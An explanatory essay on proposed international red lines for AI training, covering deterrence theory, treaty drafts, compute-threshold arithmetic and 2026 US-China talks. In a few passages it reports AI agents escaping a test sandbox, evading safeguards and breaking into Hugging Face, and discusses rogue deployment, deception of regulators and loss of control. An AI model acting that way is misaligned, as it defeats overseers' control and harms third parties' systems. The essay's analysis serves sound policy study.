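# International red lines on AI training runs and the logic of deterrence

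## What a red line on AI training would be, and why states might want one

A red line in international politics is a limit that one or more states announce in advance, warning that crossing it will bring a response. A red line on AI training would set such a limit on the computations developers use to create new AI models. It could be a clause in a treaty between the major powers or a threat from one government to another. Researchers, campaigners and strategists have proposed versions of both. Most of these proposals start from the view that certain AI systems would be too dangerous for any country to build on its own authority, and most borrow concepts from Cold War nuclear strategy.

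### Training runs and their size

A current AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips pass text, images or practice problems through the model, measure how far its output falls short, and shift the weights slightly in the direction that would have given a better result. The chips repeat this step for weeks or months. The result is a file that its owner can copy, move or hide, whereas the run that produced it took up a building full of machines. This is one reason the proposals focus on training.

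A large run needs chips, electricity to power and cool them, data, and staff who can keep the whole thing working. Computing power dominates the bill: Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, report that leading AI companies spend far more on it than on researchers or data. The most advanced runs require many thousands of top-end chips, as Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development.)

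Analysts measure the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for 100 days, would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An outsider who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have been running can therefore make a fair guess at the size of the run.

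The size of a training run matters because it has been a rough guide to the model's ability. Nobody can predict exactly what a model will be able to do, but larger runs have fairly regularly produced better models. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and steady improvement as runs grew by fifteen orders of magnitude.

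The size of a training run has become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures of ability. The group's paper *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) attributes the speed-up to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Part of these models' ability comes from extra computation when they are used, which the size of the training run doesn't measure. Whether to set a numerical limit, and where, is a separate and difficult question.

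### Two fears about another country's training run

The first fear is that a state, or a company on its territory, loses control of an AI system it has built. A system capable enough to resist correction would pursue goals its makers never intended, and the damage would extend to other countries. Barnett and Scher regard this as the default outcome if developers soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and they think human extinction is the likely result. Many researchers think the danger is much lower, but a foreign government that agrees with them could still object, because a state that races to build such a system imposes the risk on everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this risk with that of the first atomic test in 1945. Before that test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance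 of igniting the atmosphere. They expect that officials who fear falling behind a rival could come to tolerate a risk of ten per cent or more.

Loss of control became less abstract in 2026. In July, roughly 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, were taking a hacking test inside a closed environment. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, they turned an internal software store into a message board, coordinated with one another, got around the barriers to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems. The agents were still trying to complete the tasks their developers had set, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. The incident was a long way from an AI system seizing power,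 but it showed that agents can reach and damage a third party's systems without any human ordering it. Shortly before, METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous AI capabilities, had published its *Progress Report* (2026) on the internal models of four leading companies. It judged that agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge.

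The other fear is that the state keeps control of its AI and uses it to dominate everyone else. Nuclear-armed states are hard to coerce today because they can retaliate after almost any attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe how very capable AI might remove that protection by locating hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a missile shield work. It would also speed up all military research at once. Strategists call the result a decisive strategic advantage, which is the ability to get one's way in every domain and to keep that position indefinitely.

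There are good reasons to doubt that any state could achieve dominance. Patell and Guest (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it finds acceptable, which would require a series of technical successes. But they also argue that a government that thinks its survival is at stake might attack to stop a project that would never have delivered dominance. Private companies do most of the training, but that does little to reassure rivals. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

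Both fears grow with the prospect of an automated AI research loop, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Many authors call this recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who prefer "intelligence recursion", imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies sped up AI research only tenfold, they would make a decade of progress in a year. A lead of a few months could then become very large, and people would have less time to check each successive generation.

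No company has AI that can improve itself without human help, but the human share of the work is shrinking. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic's Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's measured AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with humans overseeing it. It did not work fully alone in any area. METR then spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times), and that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent, so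 outsiders have to take much of it on trust.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple game-theory model to show why a rival may feel unable to sit out such a race. It starts from a nuclear standoff. Let V be what a state gains from a first strike that disarms its enemy, π the chance that the strike succeeds, D the destruction the state suffers if it fails, and I the cost of mounting it. If waiting keeps the peace and has a value of zero, striking is better than waiting only when πV − (1 − π)D − I is above zero, which means that V must exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With D at 100 and I at 1, V must exceed about 12 if the chance of success is 90 per cent, but 910 if it is 10 per cent. Secure retaliatory forces push π towards zero, so waiting is the better choice.

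In the model's AI race, waiting does not have that advantage, because the follower ends up with almost nothing if the leader succeeds and suffers the full catastrophe if the leader loses control. This conclusion depends on the assumption that second place is worth almost nothing, which Patell and Guest urge readers to doubt. But political leaders who accept the assumption have a reason to race or to stop the other side, and a red line is meant to give them a third option.

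### The vocabulary of deterrence

To deter a state is to keep it from doing something it might want to do. Strategists distinguish two ways to do this. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm after the act, as the United States did when it promised nuclear retaliation for a Soviet attack. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed. NATO troops in the Baltic states, for example, make it harder for Russia to seize territory quickly. In *What Deters and Why*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, Mazarr, Chan and colleagues (2018) note that some classic theorists think denial is more persuasive, because a rival can see defences but has to guess at intentions. A threat to sabotage a rival's training run, the core of the 2025 proposal for "mutual assured AI malfunction", would mainly be deterrence by denial.

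Compellence uses threats to make a state stop or undo something it is already doing. In late 1990 the UN Security Council gave Iraq a deadline to leave Kuwait and authorised force if it stayed. Iraq did not leave, and war followed. A limit on AI training would be compellence if a current project had already passed it, because states would have to publicly abandon something they had paid for. If the limit were far above any existing run, they would only have to refrain from a future step. Mazarr and colleagues find a similar difficulty in military crises, where backing down becomes harder once a state has begun its preparations.

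Credibility is how far the target believes that the other side can and will carry out its threat. Soviet leaders had little reason to doubt that the United States would defend its own territory, but more reason to doubt that it would risk nuclear war over West Berlin. Assurance is the matching promise that the target will be safe if it complies, and the target has to believe that too. President Kennedy gave such an assurance in 1962 when he pledged not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles.

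A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from gaining a dangerous capability. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. A pre-emptive attack responds to a threat that seems imminent. The usual example is Israel's assault on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians dispute how imminent an Egyptian attack was. A strike on a datacentre to stop a model that might become dangerous next year would be preventive.

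These terms fit together in a simple comparison. The target of a threat, as Schaub (2009) explains, weighs the expected value of defying it against the expected value of complying. In simplified form, deterrence holds when

pB − qC < A

where B is the benefit of the forbidden run, p the chance that it succeeds despite interference, C the punishment, q the chance that the punishment comes, and A the value of complying. Denial lowers p and punishment raises C. Credibility governs the target's own estimates of p and q, which may differ widely from those of the state making the threat. Assurance raises A, and it is easy to forget. If leaders expect that compliance will leave them at the mercy of a rival who cheats, A is a large negative number, and a threat that would otherwise suffice may fail.

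### The five links

A red line therefore deters only if five conditions hold together.

1. The other side must know the line. Mazarr and his co-authors examined 39 American attempts since 1945 to protect other countries from attack, and found no identifiable failure in which the United States had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions. Their cases concern invasions, which are much easier to define than a forbidden computation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the people who matter must already believe in a system of deterrence for it to work, and that someone may always fail to get the word.

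2. Someone must see the crossing in time. If a run lasts three months, a rival has at most those three months to notice it, decide and act before a finished model exists. The most feared development may also give little warning. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme runaway in automated AI research may be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

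3. The response must work. Sabotage, sanctions or force has to stop the project, or at least delay it long enough to matter. Barnett and Scher identify an awkward requirement for any system that relies on sabotage: AI projects need security good enough to keep criminals and terrorists out, yet poor enough for rival governments to see in and interfere.

4. The target must believe in the response. A capable state can still fail here, because leaders who badly want something discount the warnings against it. When the Soviet leadership considered invading Afghanistan in 1979, its fear of losing an allied government led it to play down the risks.

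5. Compliance must bring safety. In the RAND cases, states attacked out of desperation at least as often as out of opportunism, so a threat that frightens its target without offering a way out can provoke the act it was supposed to prevent. Patell and Guest give two reasons why reassurance is especially hard with AI. A promise made today may not bind a country that AI has since made far stronger, and the intentions behind the promise can change along with the people in office.

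Deterrence can fail if any one of the five conditions fails. If each condition had an independent 80 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold about 33 per cent of the time. In practice the conditions are not independent, and weakness in one tends to weaken others. A government that cannot tell a forbidden training run from an ordinary one will struggle to make a believable threat, because it may miss a violation. It will struggle just as much to credibly promise safety to states that comply, because it may attack them by mistake.

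## Who has proposed a line, and how governments have responded

The people who want a red line on AI training disagree about what it should forbid. Some would cap the size of training runs. Others would forbid certain dangerous behaviours, or ban the development of superintelligence by any method. A few would rely on threats instead of an agreement. As of early December 2026, governments had adopted none of these ideas, although the United States and China had begun to talk about AI risks.

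### Caps on the size of a training run

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in TIME magazine that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. Under his proposal, states would shut down large clusters of chips, track every AI chip sold, and limit the computing power anyone could use for training. They would lower that limit as training methods improved, because developers could then get the same capability from less computation.

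The article became notorious for its proposals for dealing with countries outside the halt. Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue datacentre by airstrike, and should fear a breach of the halt more than a shooting war. He also thought nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. Many readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Within days he explained that he meant conventional force in support of an international agreement, and was not proposing first use of nuclear weapons.

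Yudkowsky described a red line with both a limit and a response, but he gave no figure for the limit. He also did not explain how states would tell a rogue cluster from an ordinary one, or how they would keep a strike on a nuclear-armed state's datacentre from escalating into a larger war.

Later that year, Andrea Miotti, then at the London AI company Conjecture, drafted a 14-article treaty that would set a ceiling, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). States would prohibit the development, possession and use of any AI system, civilian or military, trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they were following safeguards such as outside audits and risk estimates. States would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence of any size, though a future international agency could lift this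 ban if it found compelling evidence that states could build such systems safely. State representatives would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected them to lower as algorithms improved.

These limits are low. The 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example performs about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, so it would pass the lower limit in 50 seconds and the upper one in about 14 hours. Training GPT-4 took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates, some 20 times the upper limit. The draft would therefore have been a case of compellence, because it would have obliged the United States to withdraw a product that millions of people were already using.

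Miotti's draft describes how to stop a run in more detail than Yudkowsky's article does. Each state would prepare and regularly test an emergency plan for halting a run before it crossed the cap or immediately afterwards. Each state would also report where its large concentrations of chips were, negotiate rules for outside inspectors, and join a hotline between national leaders. A state that suspected a violation would report it to the UN Security Council.

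However, each government would mainly police its own companies. The draft commits members to settle disputes peacefully and gives them no right to use force against a violator or a non-member. The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, could each veto a Security Council response to their own violations. Later authors have tried to close such gaps. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted its own agreement, and some researchers want states to declare their training runs to one another.

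### Forbidden behaviours

A cap on FLOP treats size as a stand-in for danger. The alternative is to name the dangers directly. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a list of this kind in Beijing. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They agreed that no AI system should

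- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance,
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence,
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction,
- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm, or
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

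They also asked governments to register models above certain levels of computing power or ability, and to work towards international agreements.

Events in 2026 showed how hard it would be to apply such wording. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face without a human ordering it, but whether the harm was serious enough to count is a matter of judgement. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's measured AI research, but humans oversee the work, so the company could reasonably argue that it approves and assists it. A government that wanted to respond to a violation would first have to win that kind of argument. Timing is also a problem, because testers can examine a model's behaviour only after most or all of the training run is over. To stop the run in advance, a government would have to predict what the model would be able to do.

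The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the best-known campaign for red lines, began in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including several Nobel laureates. It urged governments to agree internationally on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. The lines would build on existing international frameworks and company promises, and would bind all providers of advanced AI equally.

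The signatories did not say in the call where the lines should be. They named a wide range of dangers, from engineered pandemics and the manipulation of children to mass unemployment and loss of control. This breadth probably helped attract signatories who disagree about which danger matters most. It also left governments 15 months to settle the hardest question, where to draw the lines, and to set up enforcement. A government could satisfy the call without restricting training, for example by banning particular uses of finished models.

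### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much narrower demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The signatories came from across American politics and included Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; and Admiral Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The statement is about 30 words long and has no threshold, treaty text or means of enforcement.

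Miotti, who by then headed the campaign group ControlAI, supplied some of what was missing in a June 2026 article for the online magazine Persuasion. Under his plan, the United States would first prohibit superintelligence at home and adopt a policy of preventing its development everywhere. It would then work with other countries on an agreement requiring each member to restrain its own developers and let the others verify this. If anyone outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. He does not mention airstrikes or sabotage.

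Miotti thinks states could monitor such a ban because advanced AI depends on a few companies and very large datacentres. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. The datacentres use as much power as small cities, and researchers at the Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images. Miotti's main reason for urgency is that he expects monitoring to become harder, perhaps within a few years, as better algorithms and smaller chips reduce what a developer needs.

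Unlike the 2023 draft, a ban on superintelligence would not affect existing models, so it is easier to ask for. But nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, and Miotti's article gives no figure or test for deciding.

Miotti's case also depends on the claim that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building a technology that could overpower every government. That is true for leaders who expect to lose control of it, but those who expect to keep control have a strong reason to build it first. They would accept a ban only if they changed their minds or feared the consequences of breaking it. Miotti has found some political support. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the threat of extinction and called for binding limits. US Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence.

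In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), under which a state could threaten sabotage without a ban or a treaty. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted a treaty backed by force.

### Company heads ask for a slower pace

In September 2026 the people in charge of some of the largest training runs began asking for restraint themselves. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so work on the risks can keep up. He said AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that competitive pressure within the United States could not justify recklessness. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models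 that month, after one of them got around its safeguards and reached the internet. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

Amodei went further on 30 November, saying Anthropic would delay the start of its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of a training run, by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days after training a leading model before using it in research to make later models more capable. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects are continuing, which Amodei concedes will recover some of the lost time. Still, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay is a real disadvantage.

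He asked Congress for much stronger measures, The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports. The government would be able to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train the next ones, and assess the risks before each new training run as well as before release. Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, with new safeguards required at each threshold.

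The 60-to-90-day wait comes closest to a red line against an automated AI research loop, because it would force a break between one generation of models and the next. A foreign government would find it very hard to check compliance, because satellite images of a datacentre cannot show how recent a model the engineers inside are using.

Amodei's proposals are for American law, and he also supports three bills that would tighten export controls on AI chips and related technology. In his September essay, he had warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead if American ones slowed down. Slowing down at home while holding China back looks from Washington like a way to allow more caution, but it could easily look from Beijing like an attempt to lock in the American lead.

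Several prominent Chinese experts rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong that same week. *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a report from the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, gives their arguments. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, said that development comes before everything else. He would restrict only systems that might exceed their design limits or change their goals by themselves. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and the market should decide the pace, rather than appeals from powerful people with interests at stake. He favours safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

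The forum's moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, accepted that AI had begun to improve itself, but he too preferred to focus on how models behave. None of these experts speaks for the Chinese government, but their comments suggest that China might accept a line against certain behaviours, like those on the Beijing list, more readily than a limit on training.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

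China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it. Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. He and Trump agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to continue the dialogue in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They did not agree to any limits on AI, including on training.

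Xi's and Trump's public remarks differed widely. In his opening speech, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI is "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he puts the American lead at a year or more and accuses China of wanting to stop American progress. If he believes that, he will see a shared limit as a concession to the country that is behind.

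The incident channel could still be useful. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents like OpenAI's broke into Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that this was not a deliberate attack. A working hotline would give Washington a way to try. Its usefulness would depend largely on whether the two sides define an "incident" and on who answers the call. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same report, considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

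Bessent set modest aims for the next summit. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

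That understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Neither government has explained which operations it covers or how anyone would monitor it. It concerns the use of AI in war, so a country could keep to it while training models of any size.

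Trump sounded a little more open to regulation after Shenzhen. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports him saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they destroyed trillions of dollars of value. He also said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, which is hard to reconcile with an international limit on training.

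It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, gives 27 November as the confirmed date, and on 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the meeting as due. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened or what came of it. Officials may have met without publicity. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

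### Britain's proposal and the end-of-2026 deadline

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The outline of the compact includes no cap on training or ban on superintelligence, although Burnham spoke of drawing a line in the sand. Disclosure and independent checks could later help states enforce a limit if they agreed on one.

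Governments have not met the Global Call's deadline of the end of 2026, and with less than four weeks left they almost certainly won't. There is no international agreement on red lines for AI. The closest thing is the unwritten understanding on military decisions, which binds at most two countries and has no known means of verification.

No state appears to have publicly declared a training run to be a red line. The US government has intervened against models after they were trained. After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities, the Trump administration set up voluntary reviews of new models before release. It later used export controls to bar foreigners from Mythos and a weaker version, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both.

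The United States has done the most to limit another country's training runs, through its controls on chips. The best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and on 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted the advanced chips they can rent in datacentres abroad, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. These controls are a form of denial, but Washington has not named a kind of run that China must avoid, or offered to relax the controls if China avoids it. Bessent says he wants the United States to stay ahead.

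## Where the line could be drawn

Governments could define a forbidden training run by its size (such as more than 10²⁴ FLOP), by what the finished model can do (such as break into a well-defended network by itself), or by how its developers work (such as letting an AI design its successor without humans). A good line would track the danger closely, and Washington and Beijing would interpret it the same way and detect a violation early enough to act. A size limit is the easiest to write down, and most drafts start with one.

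### Counting the operations

Outsiders can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips and the time they spend on it. A developer can also work it out in advance, from the number of parameters in the model (its adjustable weights) and the number of tokens in the training data (the words and word fragments it reads):

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations each parameter needs for each token. Applying the parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct it takes about four more operations. The factor usually lies between 5 and 8, according to *Hugging Carbon* (2026), a study of emissions from AI training. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. For these models, *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only the parameters used for each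 token.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each delivering 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in practice, performs 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finishes the run in 2.25 million seconds, or 26 days.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would have inspectors approve and monitor runs above 10²² FLOP, and would ban runs above 10²⁴. One reason for the lower limit is that a hobbyist is unlikely to reach it by accident, since a run of that size takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000. Models of that size have also looked harmless so far. The upper limit is a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used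 to train DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, which leaves some margin for better training methods. The paper describes its numbers as guesses.

The European Union sets its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Crossing it is legal, but the EU then presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce serious dangers and report incidents. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in a similar way.

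The largest known run of 2026 is far above all of these. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). This figure is an estimate, since the big companies don't publish such details. Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un'intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) traces it to Epoch AI, but Epoch AI's own overview still lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

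| Training compute (FLOP) | What sits there | Time on the 10,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues: monitoring begins | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues: ban begins | 2.9 days |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | The example above | 26 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU: extra duties begin | 29 days |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 (2023) | 61 days |
| 10²⁶ | California: extra duties begin | 9.5 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (2025) | 4 years |
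| about 10²⁷ | GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 7.9 years |

A low limit catches a lot of harmless work. *ÜberWeb* estimates that training Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model small enough to run on a good laptop, took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because its developers used 36 trillion tokens. MIRI would ban a new run like that. A high limit catches fewer models at first, but more over time. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, in February 2025. On current trends, there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

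A low size limit leaves a wide margin between the first violation and a dangerous model, but very little time to catch the violation in progress. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month. At that rate, the site would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 minutes. No rival government could notice, deliberate and respond in that time, so MIRI's draft requires states to report runs before they begin.

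### How a fixed number erodes

A limit in FLOP gets weaker every year, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a run of size L done t years from now will match a run of size L × rᵗ today. If r is 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years will match one of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. A developer who stayed just inside MIRI's limit would have a model as good as the one in the 26-day example by late 2028.

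The threefold figure is close to the 2.83 that Ho and colleagues found in 2024, as quoted in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, or about ninefold when counting only the models that make the best use of their compute. The ninefold estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 3 to 40.

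| Yearly fall in compute needed | What a 10²⁴ run would match after two years | Years until a 10²⁴ run matches today's 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 |
| 9-fold | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 |

The last column extrapolates these estimates a long way. It assumes that the savings will continue at the same pace and work as well for small runs as for large ones, and there is some reason to doubt both assumptions. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as runs get bigger: the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and data. If that is right, a cap that kept every run small would also slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. But this finding rests partly on extrapolation,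 and I would not want a treaty to depend on it.

Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. Automation could also raise the average rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that finding better algorithms is ordinary research and engineering, which AI may take over relatively early.

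Even so, a cap would slow AI progress considerably. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. Training methods have also become about three times as efficient each year, so the combined effect is like multiplying compute by 15. A fixed cap would leave only the threefold gain from efficiency. To limit that gain, Scher and colleagues would ban research into better training methods. They would also let the head of the treaty's technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it, so either country could prevent a lower limit from lasting longer than that.

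Lowering the limit would work only temporarily. If training efficiency tripled each year, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in a little over four years to keep the ability of permitted models constant. The ban would then apply to a week of training on 16 chips. If the trend continued, governments would eventually have to police home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both doubtful in practice and morally undesirable.

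The International Atomic Energy Agency defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb. For decades, it has set this at 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. Critics have long argued that both figures are too high, since a skilled designer needs less, but physics limits how small the amount can be. If the amount shrank threefold a year, 8 kilograms of plutonium would become about 900 grams after two years and 33 grams after five.

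The agency's inspectors use the number to plan their work so that they would notice if that much material went missing. A shortfall leads to questions and more inspections rather than automatic punishment, so MIRI's monitoring limit of 10²² FLOP is a closer parallel to the agency's number than MIRI's ban is.

### What the total leaves out

The formula describes pre-training, in which a model learns by predicting text. A bigger pre-training run doesn't always produce a better model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a disappointment in early 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

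Much of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning after pre-training. The model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to favour what worked. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about 6. For the 100-billion-parameter model, a trillion tokens of practice would take about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 9 per cent of the compute used in its pre-training. The improvement can be disproportionately large for the compute used. A developer could also argue that generating the attempts is ordinary use of the model and shouldn't count as training.

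MIRI's draft has a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. This would have stopped a project described in *Thomson* (2026), in which developers retrained an existing model with about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly five times MIRI's limit but less than a twentieth of the EU's. Under MIRI's rule, developers would be tempted to divide such a project into five smaller ones, so the parties would have to agree on when one run ends and the next begins.

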